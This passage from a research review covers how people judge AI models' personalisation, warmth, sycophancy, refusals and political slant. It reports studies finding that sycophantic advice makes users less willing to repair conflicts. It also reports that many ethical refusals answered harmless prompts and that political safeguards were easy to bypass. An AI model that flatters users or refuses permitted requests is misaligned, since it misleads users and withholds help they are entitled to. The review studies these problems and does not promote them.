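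Participants also rated how personalised each model seemed. The individual model scored 6.99 points above the generic one, and the pooled model, which had no information about the user, scored 5.54 points above it. The prompted model had a description of the user but scored 3.88 points below the generic one. Participants picked which first answer felt most personal to them, and it was also their favourite in 79.4 per cent of trials, so people may well call an answer personal because they like it.

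The prompted model's poor result was partly due to its base model. Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between its versions as minimal, but half of the participants talked to a version with 70 billion parameters, and they rated it 6 points lower than the others rated the version with 8 billion. By a rough calculation from the regressions, the smaller version scored only about one point below the generic model, and the larger one about seven. The smaller version is the fairer comparison because it has the same base as the generic model, and its result suggests that a personal description did little harm and no good. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small open models and had not optimised the prompts, and commercial assistants may use personal information better.

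### Longer, more specific and more agreeable

The tuned models' first answers were about 50 characters longer than the generic model's, and every additional 100 characters multiplied by 1.57 the odds that a participant would choose an answer. Length alone should therefore raise a tuned model's odds by about 25 per cent, compared with the pooled model's total advantage of 31 per cent.

| Comparison with the generic model | Pooled | Pooled, adjusted for length | Individual | Individual, adjusted for length |
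|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favourite first answer | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Rating, in points | +4.33 | +2.54 | +5.78 | +3.26 |

After adjustment for answer length, participants were no more likely to pick the pooled model's first answer than the generic model's. The individual model kept a small lead over the generic model, which Kirk and colleagues take as evidence that personal tuning does more than lengthen answers. That evidence is less convincing when the individual model is compared with the pooled one, because after the same adjustment the two were equally likely to rank first and their ratings differed by 0.7 points.

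Adjusting for length may also remove too much. People write more to a model they like, so in the rankings and ratings, preference itself accounts for some of the conversation's length. A longer answer may also contain more useful advice. Looking only at the opening turn avoids the first problem but not the second.

To find out what else had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. The tuned models scored 0.46 points higher than the other two on specificity, or how concrete their advice was and how well it fit the user's situation. For example, a specific answer to the user who wants to quit her job might suggest checking her notice period and saving three months' rent, rather than just thinking it over carefully. The tuned models were also more sycophantic, by 0.50 points, and more relationship-seeking, by 0.63, meaning they presented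 themselves more as companions. They were very slightly less opinionated.

At a given length, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.88 points higher. The increase was 2.25 points for sycophancy, 1.11 for relationship-seeking and close to zero for opinionatedness. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait changed in the models gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These add up to about 4 of the roughly 7 points that separated the two tuned models from the other two. Just over half of those 4 points came from more specific advice, which few people would object to, but the rest came from traits that may harm users over time.

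This division is only approximate, because nobody varied the traits independently. When a user became more agreeable, the model also tended to become more sycophantic on its next turn, and the reverse happened more weakly. So someone who was enjoying a conversation may have drawn out the flattery that seems to explain the high rating. GPT-5.4's scores were very consistent when it repeated them, but people might have scored the conversations differently.

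### How well people agreed with themselves

Participants ranked and rated the same four conversations within minutes. The model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent by chance. A single choice is therefore weak evidence of what a person wants, even when she has just had four full conversations. Participants may not have been careless, since the two tuned models were very similar and someone who hardly cares which comes first can easily order them differently the next time.

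The data also contain weak evidence of lasting differences between people. Across the four trials, some participants ranked the prompted model first more often than others did, by more than the analysis attributes to chance. Converted into probabilities, its estimates imply that a typical participant ranked the smaller version first about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent for someone one standard deviation more favourable to it and 7 per cent for someone one standard deviation less favourable. However, each participant's model had a different prompt, so some participants may have ranked it first more often because their prompt was better.

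Developers often use language models in place of human judges, and Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play each participant. Given the participant's profile and the real transcripts, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite in 40.1 per cent of trials. When it held the conversations itself, it picked the favourite in 32.3 per cent, not far above chance. It also ranked the model listed first in its input as the best 44.9 per cent of the time, and the model listed last only 7.2 per cent of the time. People showed just a slight preference for the model on the right of the screen. Averaged over all participants, GPT-4o still put the four models in nearly the right order. Simulated users may therefore help to find the version that most people like, but they are poor at identifying who would prefer a different one.

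### Why the personal codes added so little

If people have strong and lasting differences in taste, a model tuned to each person should easily beat one tuned to the average. The simplest reading of PRISM-X is that people mostly want the same things from this kind of model: fuller, more specific and more agreeable answers. Kirk and colleagues had thought that training on people with contradictory wishes might produce a model that suited nobody well, but they found no sign of this.

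The codes may also have been learned from too little data. Each PRISM participant gave about 46 ratings, spread over roughly five conversations and many different prompts. That is too few to detect a mild preference between even two models, so the ratings provide little information about a person's taste. The ratings were also two years old.

Another possibility is that the pooled model was already partly personalized. Even without a code, someone who asks about prayer gets the kind of answer that people who asked about prayer tended to like. Kirk and colleagues note that if participants returned to the same topics and wrote in the same style, the pooled model could adapt to them through their prompts. The answers in the training data also came only from models available in 2023. If none of those models gave the sort of answer a person wanted, the code could not have learned to produce it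 from her ratings.

Kirk and colleagues could have better separated these explanations by giving some participants a model that used a stranger's code. If people liked it as much as the model with their own code, personal taste would not explain the individual model's small lead, and the extra training objective would be a likelier cause. If they liked it less, the codes must have captured something real about each person, even from so few ratings.

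For these participants, a better shared target produced most of the measured gain. The pooled model achieved three-quarters of the individual model's improvement in ratings in the main analysis, and more than nine-tenths among people who saw no errors. A developer with a similar model and similar data would do better to improve the shared target before tuning models to individuals. But this evidence comes from one small Llama model, one method of learning personal codes, and conversations that lasted a few minutes. Individual tuning might achieve much more with hundreds of recent ratings from each person and answers that differ more widely.

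## Warmth, flattery and companionship

The tuned models that people preferred in PRISM-X were also more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking than the untuned model. Because the tuning changed several traits together, the experiment couldn't show how much people like each trait or whether they would still like it after a month. Other researchers have since changed a single trait and followed the people who used the model.

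### Differences in manner between current models

As of October 2026, *AI Model Evaluations*, a list of the tests that the company Artificial Analysis runs on AI models, includes AA-PersonalityBench. This test covers how models communicate rather than whether they are correct. It combines 30 judged personality traits into 8 indexes and includes 21 further measurements of communication. It does not measure what users prefer, so finding that one model is much warmer than another would not show how many people want the warmer one.

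*Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for the same purpose, gives a simple example of such differences. Several models correctly explained what HTTP stands for, but the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o used more bold type and emojis than the API version, and a Gemini model gave a longer answer.

These differences may be fairly shallow. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) argue in *Same Voice, Different Lab* that the personalities of leading models are converging, and that developers seem to have reached a tacit consensus on how an assistant should behave. Both findings can be true, since two models can format their answers differently and still be equally encouraging. If the convergence is real, a user who wants a cool, impersonal assistant has few options, and her choice among existing products won't show that she wants one.

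### Turning one trait up and down

The most careful experiment on a single trait is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The team, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how strongly a model behaved like a companion. Relationship-seeking behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of being invested in the user. A strongly relationship-seeking model might tell a user who is sick of her job that it once felt trapped too and has been hoping she would write.

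To control the trait, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. They trained the vector on pairs of answers to the same message, one relationship-seeking ($y_1$) and one relationship-avoiding ($y_2$), which language models had written from a rubric. The loss is close to that of DPO:

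$$-\log \sigma\left(d\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x, dv)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x)} - d\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x, dv)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x, dv)$ is the probability of an answer when the program adds $d$ times the vector $v$ to the activations, and $d$ is randomly 1 or −1. Unlike DPO, this training changes only $v$, not the model. Because $d$ takes both signs, minimising the loss trains $v$ to favour the companionable answer when added and the cool one when subtracted.

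A multiplier $\lambda$ controls the strength of the trained vector. Kirk and colleagues applied the vector to Llama 3.1-70B at five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to 1 (the most relationship-seeking). A system prompt can also change the model's manner, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, prompted models moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point.

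In a preliminary study, 297 people judged that the model became steadily more relationship-seeking, and no less coherent, as the steering got stronger. The steered versions stayed within 2 to 5 per cent of the ordinary model on most of twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities, so differences in ability explain little of the later results.

Sycophancy did rise with the multiplier, from a test score of 36.9 per cent at −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5. If the score rose steadily, the two most extreme versions in the main trial differed by about 34 percentage points. This fits the earlier Oxford finding that models trained to be warm agree with users more and make more mistakes. So even in this trial, people who rated a warmer model were also rating a more sycophantic one.

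### A month with the same model

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the population in age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to one version of the model, and 1,996 people had at least one conversation with it. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned half to discuss their emotional wellbeing and personal lives and half to debate UK policy, and they gave a random half a model with access to earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey a month later.

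The next table compares people who had a relationship-seeking version with those who had a relationship-avoiding one. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
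| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions more but didn't find them more helpful. The margin of error on helpfulness is about 2 points either way, so a large difference is unlikely. The researchers compared these versions with models they had made colder than normal, so the advantage over an ordinary assistant would probably be smaller.

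Liking peaked at the moderate warmth setting of 0.5 and was lower at 1, where Kirk and colleagues think displays of emotion and claims of lived experience began to put people off. A developer who compared only the ordinary model with the moderate one would find that people preferred the warmer model, and might wrongly conclude that they would like an even warmer one more.

Current models may already be close to the level of relationship-seeking that people like most. GPT-4.1 rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, and ratings rose by about 0.95 points per year of release. The median 2025 model corresponded to a multiplier of 0.28, but the trial did not test any multipliers between 0 and 0.5.

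The preference also shrank with time. After the first conversation, people with a relationship-seeking model rated it 11 points more engaging than people with a relationship-avoiding model rated theirs. The rating then fell by 0.17 points per session for the warmer models and rose by 0.19 for the colder ones, so the lead in session $t$ was roughly

$$11 - 0.36\,(t - 1)$$

This gives the warmer models a lead of about 4 points in the twentieth session and an average lead of 7.6 over the month, close to the 7.4 in the table. A test based on one conversation, which is how developers usually collect preference data, would therefore overstate the average lead by nearly half. It would still show correctly which models people preferred, since the warmer ones stayed ahead to the end. If the lead kept shrinking at the same rate, it would vanish after about twelve more sessions, but the trial ended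 too early to test this.

Memory made almost no difference to how much people liked the model, although they clearly noticed it. Friendliness can evidently make an answer seem tailored to someone. Even when the model had no memory, participants thought the relationship-seeking versions remembered them better, by 13 points. PRISM-X similarly found that people tended to call their favourite answer the most personal one.

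### What an average peak can hide

Average ratings can peak at moderate warmth even when most people would prefer a different level. Suppose three users like multipliers of 0, 0.5 and 1 best, and each user's rating falls in proportion to the square of the distance from her favourite. Their average rating peaks at 0.5, although only one of them would choose that setting.

Each participant in the main trial used only one version, so we can't tell which of the five they would have chosen. How much the ratings vary at each setting could still provide a clue. If everyone wanted the same moderate setting, ratings should vary about equally at every setting. In the example with three users, who want different settings, ratings agree fairly well at 0.5 but differ widely at 1, because one person loves the extreme version and another hates it. Kirk and colleagues report the average rating at each setting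 but don't compare how much the ratings vary.

The preliminary study's 297 participants talked to four versions at the same time and ranked them by preference. Each person did this only once, so the rankings don't show whether a preference for warmth would last.

Differences between people are clearer in their answers about companionship. Before the trial, 33 per cent of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Younger people were more likely to have done so, and heavy users of AI were much more likely. A change in warmth probably matters far more to people who use AI for companionship every day than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

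### Attachment and wellbeing

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person can want something more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild form of this by comparing how people rated the model with how sad they felt when each week's conversations ended.

Sadness rose over the month in every group. It rose faster among participants using the relationship-seeking versions, while those versions became less appealing. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. They were also about to lose a small income from the study, which paid £12 an hour plus bonuses, and this may have saddened some of them. But everyone was paid, so pay can't explain the difference between the versions.

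At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the model. Because this took extra time, the choice is more telling than a questionnaire answer. 44 per cent said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as among people who had had only one session. The relationship-seeking versions as a whole did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones. The moderate version had the highest rate, but the coldest version also had a high rate. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for the others.

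The researchers then sorted people by whether their own liking and wanting had gone up or down.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Did not rise | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the last pattern as a sign of dependency forming. One more person showed it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. With their odds ratio of 1.28, this implies a rise from about 21 to 25 per cent of people. When the model was relationship-seeking and the conversations were also emotional, one more person showed it for every 11, a rise from about 18 to 27 per cent.

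This is good evidence that people reacted differently, but "dependency" is a strong word for it. A fifth of those with a deliberately cold model showed the same pattern, which includes any fall in liking combined with any rise in wanting, however small. Someone whose liking fell from 90 to 85 while her sadness at stopping rose from 20 to 25 would count. Overall, wanting rose for 68 per cent of participants and liking fell for 41 per cent. If the two trends were unrelated, 28 per cent of people would have shown both, but fewer did. The effect of warmth alone was also borderline, with a one-sided $p$-value of 0.025.

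Relationship-seeking in a model had no detectable effect on users' mental health after four weeks. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05, and 0.04 on social health, with a margin of 0.06. People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but this effect faded over the month.

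People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This doesn't show that the personal conversations hurt them, because they were no worse off than people who had a single session, while the policy debaters were a little better off than that group. The researchers also didn't assign people at random between the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

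Some people could have gained and others lost even though the average effect was near zero. The exposure was also small. Twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes add up to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, which some users of companion apps may well spend in a day or two. The questionnaires detected neither harm nor benefit to the average adult from modest use, and we can't tell from the trial what happens to a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night.

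### Flattery and quarrels

Sycophancy may do more damage than friendliness, because it affects what people believe about themselves and others. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested the effects of sycophantic advice about conflicts between people. In two experiments, participants rated the sycophantic model's answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to try to repair the conflict.

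The likely reason is that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or raise their point of view. Suppose the user who wants to quit has fallen out with a colleague over shifts. A flattering model tells her that she was right to stand up for herself, while a franker one agrees that she was treated badly but asks whether the colleague knew she had a doctor's appointment. The flattering answer is more pleasant to read, and the colleague isn't asked which answer is better.

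The paper argues that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable people or those who know little about technology. If so, a developer can't solve the problem by protecting a few groups. But an effect found across a broad population can still vary in size from person to person. The average rating could be higher for flattering answers even if a sizeable minority of participants found the flattery irritating and rated it lower. To identify those people, researchers would have to give each participant several sycophantic and several frank answers and see whether the same people kept choosing the frank ones.

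Willingness to repair a conflict is also only a stated intention. People may still make up with their colleagues once they have calmed down, and sometimes the user is in the right and has nothing to repair. The result is worrying mainly because the model that made people less conciliatory was also the one they wanted to use again.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI has had to deal with both too much and too little warmth. When it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it said that small tests before release had suggested users liked the new version. Those users probably did prefer it at the time, but OpenAI decided not to follow that preference.

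OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Krishna and colleagues recount that users complained the new model had a colder, more mechanical personality. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers and later retired it.

The two episodes could mean that most people like moderate warmth and object to both extremes. They could also mean that different people objected each time, with some users hating the flattery in April and others missing their companion in August. We can't tell which from the public complaints, because nobody knows how many people complained both times.

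The August protests show that some people cared a great deal about which model they had. A pooled ranking would barely reflect how strongly they felt, since a vote from someone who felt she had lost a friend counts the same as one from someone with a faint preference.

It is much harder to say how many people felt this strongly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if one in a thousand had been seriously upset, that would have been half a million people, enough to fill the forums where people discuss chatbots. The protests would have looked much the same if the figure had been one in twenty. People who preferred GPT-5, or who hadn't noticed the change, had little reason to post.

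The protests also don't establish that people missed the warmth, because people can become attached to whatever they are used to. In the steering trial, participants' sadness at the end of a week's conversations averaged in the 40s on the 100-point scale, and relationship-seeking accounted for only about 6 points of difference, so most of the sadness didn't depend on how warm the model was. Participants also came to like the colder versions more over time, so some people who disliked GPT-5 in its first week may have got used to it. Unlike the trial's participants, however, they had just lost a warmer model, which could make the adjustment slower.

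A randomised test could have shown how many users preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI could have moved a random sample of users to GPT-5, left others with GPT-4o, offered both groups a free choice after a month, and counted how many in each group chose GPT-4o. Comparing the groups would also have shown how much of the attachment was habit. Counting who used GPT-4o after its return is a poor substitute, because it includes only people who paid and made the effort to select it.

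### When a choice is evidence of benefit

When someone tries two products and picks one, that is normally good evidence that it suits her better, because she can notice most of what matters when she chooses. But with warmth and flattery, several of the possible harms are invisible at that point. She can't see that a friendly answer contains a medical error, and she won't know for weeks whether she has started to rely on the model. Developers who train on immediate ratings may therefore keep strengthening a trait that pleases people now and does them no good later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this is how current models became so sociable and sycophantic, and compare it to how recommendation algorithms developed on social media.

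A developer who overrides what users choose should have evidence that the choice harms them, and for companionship this evidence is thin. Four weeks of using relationship-seeking AI made no measurable difference to people's mental health, and they still found it more engaging at the end. The lack of a lasting benefit is not a reason to make the AI less enjoyable, just as it wouldn't be for a detective novel. Some users may have no better company available, and they know more about their own lives than the developer does.

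This reply is persuasive for friendliness but less so for flattery. Part of the harm from sycophantic advice falls on the colleague or partner with whom the user doesn't make up, and the user's satisfaction can't justify that. The user also has grounds for complaint, because most people who ask whether they were wrong in a quarrel want to know the answer, and a model that tells them they were right regardless hasn't given them what they asked for. Users can likewise object to a model's claim to have been through a divorce without showing that it damages anyone's health, since people can't sensibly consent to a falsehood they believe.

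A developer could try to avoid paternalism by asking users after a month which version they would rather have had. This is better than a rating after one conversation, but the month may have changed what users want. In the steering trial, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking model became more interested in AI companionship, while a single session had no such effect. A user who says she is glad she had the warm version may have discovered something good, or the model may have created the wish that it now satisfies.

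Comparing people assigned different versions would help with this. If people who used the cool model for a month and then tried the warm one also said they would rather have had the warm one from the beginning, the developer could have some confidence in that preference. If each group preferred the version it already knew, their preferences would mostly reflect which version the developer had given them.

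## Refusals, neutrality and political slant

Developers decide how warmly a model answers, whether it answers at all, and whether it takes a side. Suppose a user asks whether her state should raise the minimum wage. One model declines, explaining that it doesn't discuss politics. A second hedges, replying that an increase would probably help low-paid workers but that economists disagree. A third presents the case for higher pay and the risk of lost jobs without taking a side. A fourth answers yes and argues for the increase.

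These answers reflect different policies, which the developers may have chosen without thinking through the details. A developer who wants a model to "avoid taking sides" could end up training it either to refuse or to present both sides, and users may react very differently to the two.

### How Arena voters score refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Arena votes on single-turn conversations. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier with 88 per cent accuracy to label the rest. Ethical refusals cite harm, law or morality, as when a model won't explain how to hack a computer. Technical refusals cite a limitation, such as having no access to today's gold price. Answers with a disclaimer mention either kind of concern but still attempt the task.

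Normal answers won 36 per cent of their votes, technical refusals 16 per cent and ethical refusals 8 per cent. Against a normal answer, an ethical refusal won only 4 per cent of the time. With length and the two models held constant, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, so refusals don't lose mainly because they tend to be short. Disclaimers reduced an answer's chances much less than refusals did, and answers with an ethical disclaimer won 27 per cent of votes against normal answers.

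Voters chose ethical refusals 9 points more often for each standard deviation of extra length. Longer refusals are more likely to include a reason or suggest an alternative, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that users in earlier studies generally preferred refusals with both. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 70 per cent of refusals gave an ethical reason and 23 per cent gave no reason, but models differed greatly in how often they gave one. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 per cent of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 per cent of its refusals.

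Pasch also argues that users accept refusals more readily when a request is clearly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11 per cent of votes when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt and 7 per cent when it didn't, and they also lost less often. But both models are probably more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, and a refusal is unlikely to lose badly to another refusal. Ties were indeed more common on flagged prompts, at 45 per cent against 38. Comparing only the cases where the other model answered normally would show whether voters were more forgiving.

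Seventy per cent of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the tool did not flag, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of these refusals were probably unnecessary, and a developer could remove them without making the model more dangerous.

A more basic limitation of the Arena results is that only the person who made the request votes on the refusal. Someone who asks for help reading an ex-partner's messages will prefer the model that helps, and the ex-partner has no vote. A low win rate therefore shows that refusals disappoint the people who receive them, which is a real drawback, but not that the model should have complied.

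### Automated judges are more lenient

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of answers that the Arena's voters had seen. Ethical refusals won 31 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 27 per cent with Llama, compared with 8 per cent among the Arena's voters. Pasch calls this difference "moderation bias".

Part of the difference arises because the two judges rarely declared ties, which raised win rates for every kind of answer. Excluding ties makes the comparison fairer.

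| Share of decisive votes won | Arena voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answers | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusals | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The bias is smaller on this measure but still large, and it is mostly limited to ethical refusals. Users liked ethical refusals less than technical ones, while both judges rated them higher. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge will therefore train a model to refuse on ethical grounds more often than its users want.

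Pasch suggests that the judges favour ethical refusals because their developers trained them to prioritise safety. Unlike the voters, the judges also hadn't written the prompts, so they lost nothing when a model refused. People reading someone else's request might be just as lenient. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the same pairs to people who didn't write the prompts.

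*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a controlled user study of how people judge refusals. Participants rated how ethically appropriate a model's response was. The way the model responded explained about 22 per cent of the variation in these ratings, while whether the user's motive was benign or harmful explained only 0.04 per cent. Participants evidently paid little attention to whether the user might misuse the response.

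### Wrong answers and abandoned conversations

People seem to prefer a wrong answer to a refusal, even though refusing may be the honest response when a model doesn't know the answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 responses each to general-knowledge questions. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. Invented answers fell in between, although participants rated them as less accurate than correct ones. Adding an explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent.

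Nahar and colleagues tested whether refusing some questions makes a model's other answers more credible, just as a doctor might seem more credible for admitting the limits of her knowledge. Participants rated answers from a model that sometimes refused as no more accurate than answers from one that never did.

The researchers also used a psychological scale to measure participants' need for cognitive closure, which is the desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity. People who scored higher gave a lower overall rating to systems that refused. But when they rated responses one at a time, they did not show a stronger preference for definite answers over refusals. The trait may affect how people judge a system overall after several refusals, or the difference on single responses may have been too small to detect. The results may not apply to someone who wants an opinion on abortion,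 because participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and the questions avoided politics and religion.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether users send a second message after a refusal. Chat models choose words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer approximates an experiment, provided that small differences between the prompts don't also affect whether people continue. Kireyev made this comparison in logs from 15 models, using only prompts with some sign of risky content.

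In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six combinations showed no clear effect. GPT-4o's refusals led to a larger drop in a sample of ordinary traffic than in one selected for risky prompts, which suggests that the effect depends on who is using the model and what they ask, as well as on the model.

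However, continuing a conversation is an ambiguous sign of satisfaction, as the number of messages was in PRISM-X, because people may continue when the model hasn't given them what they want. Refusals by GPT-3.5 made people an estimated 8 points more likely to continue, though with a very wide margin of error, and Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who tried again.

Refusals also affect which products people choose. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena votes to estimate how users trade off an answer's quality against the risk of a refusal. It finds that closed models give better answers but refuse more, which lets weaker open models compete for risky requests. If every model had the same refusal policy, the weaker models would lose this advantage.

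### Political slant in current products

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent. Grok and Arya leaned left more often than not, although their developers present them as conservative alternatives.

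AInauten News' *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that the Post sent its questions through the developer interface, without personalisation, and limited answers to 30 words. The questions drew on Dartmouth and Stanford research on 30 political topics. The Post's percentages match 24, 21 and 28 answers out of 30, so it may have asked one question on each topic. If it did, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek differed by only three answers, which could easily be chance. Both differed from Gemini by far more than chance would explain.

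A thirty-word limit leaves little room for two arguments. Gemini usually fit both in, so the limit doesn't force a model to be one-sided, but GPT-5.5 might well present both sides when it has more space. Answers may also differ in the ChatGPT app. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) tested sensitive statements on ChatGPT and Gemini and found that the web versions moderated content more cautiously than the developer interface did. Answers may also change if the assistant remembers a user's politics.

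Tests that require a model to choose a position don't measure how it answers ordinary users, because a model may pick an option when it has to and still give those users both sides. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes one such test, in which a team asked models for their positions on statements from Danish election quizzes. Brookings researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that most had safeguards against taking political positions, but that these were easy to get around, except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

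Someone also has to decide which arguments count as left-leaning, and a language model is a poor choice for this job. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content and only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. An automated judge with these errors could report a slant in answers that most readers would consider balanced.

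### How Democrats and Republicans judge slant

Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer avoided this problem by asking people to judge the slant themselves. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. Participants compared answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them, and made 180,126 evaluations.

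Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The Post found the same contrast a year later with newer models and a different method, so it is unlikely to result from the design of either test.

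Democrats saw the slant too, which makes it less likely that Republicans were just calling every answer they disagreed with biased. But people can see a slant without minding it. A Democrat may recognise that an answer on gun control favours her party and still think it is a very good answer.

The researchers then instructed models to be neutral. The models gave more ambivalent answers, and people, especially Republicans, perceived less slant. Reported satisfaction rose on average, and Republicans were modestly more interested in using the models in future. This is the best evidence that some users prefer a less slanted model, because the instruction changed the answers while the underlying model stayed the same. But satisfaction could have fallen slightly among Democrats even as the average rose, and people who say they are interested in a product may not go on to use it.

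These results don't settle whether people would choose an assistant that shares their politics. A Republican who prefers a neutral model to a left-leaning one might like a right-leaning one even better. HUMAINE found small differences between political groups, but this is weak evidence because most of its participants didn't discuss politics. A direct test would have Democrats and Republicans choose repeatedly among unlabelled left-leaning, right-leaning and both-sides versions of the same base model on political questions. Even if each party kept choosing its own side, nearly everyone could still find the both-sides version acceptable.

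### Sharing a group's opinions and being its preferred model

Researchers often measure political alignment by giving a model a survey and comparing its answers with those of the public. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes an early example, OpinionQA, which compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on questions from Pew Research. A high score can't show that a group likes a model, because the survey respondents never used it.

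The largest recent European comparison comes from Ghent University. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, gave ten models questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel had answered in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model every question 20 times in English and used its most common answer. For one person and one question, the match between person and model is

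$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_p - a_m|}{R}$$

where $a_p$ is the person's answer, $a_m$ is the model's, and $R$ is the number of options on the scale. On a five-point scale, identical answers score 1, answers one step apart score 0.8, and answers at opposite ends score 0.2. Averaging over questions and people gives each model an overall score.

Scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. The formula tends to give higher scores to models that answer in the middle of the scale, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that Claude is much closer to European opinion. Suppose a country's people are spread evenly over a five-point scale. A model that answers 3 is on average 1.2 steps away from them and scores 0.76, while a model that answers 1 is 2 steps away and scores 0.60. The model that answers 3 gets the higher score even if it picks the midpoint whatever the question. Wightman and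 colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two highest scorers, tended to answer at the midpoint.

Refusals also affect the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave no valid answer 20.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for DeepSeek V4. To compare all ten models on the same questions, the researchers dropped eight that at least one model never answered. Most of the eight concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, so the main results leave out some of the questions on which models' policies differ most.

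Comparing groups is more informative than comparing models, because every group's opinions are measured against the same model answers. Models matched the opinions of richer, better-educated and less religious people more closely.

| Groups compared | Difference in average match |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
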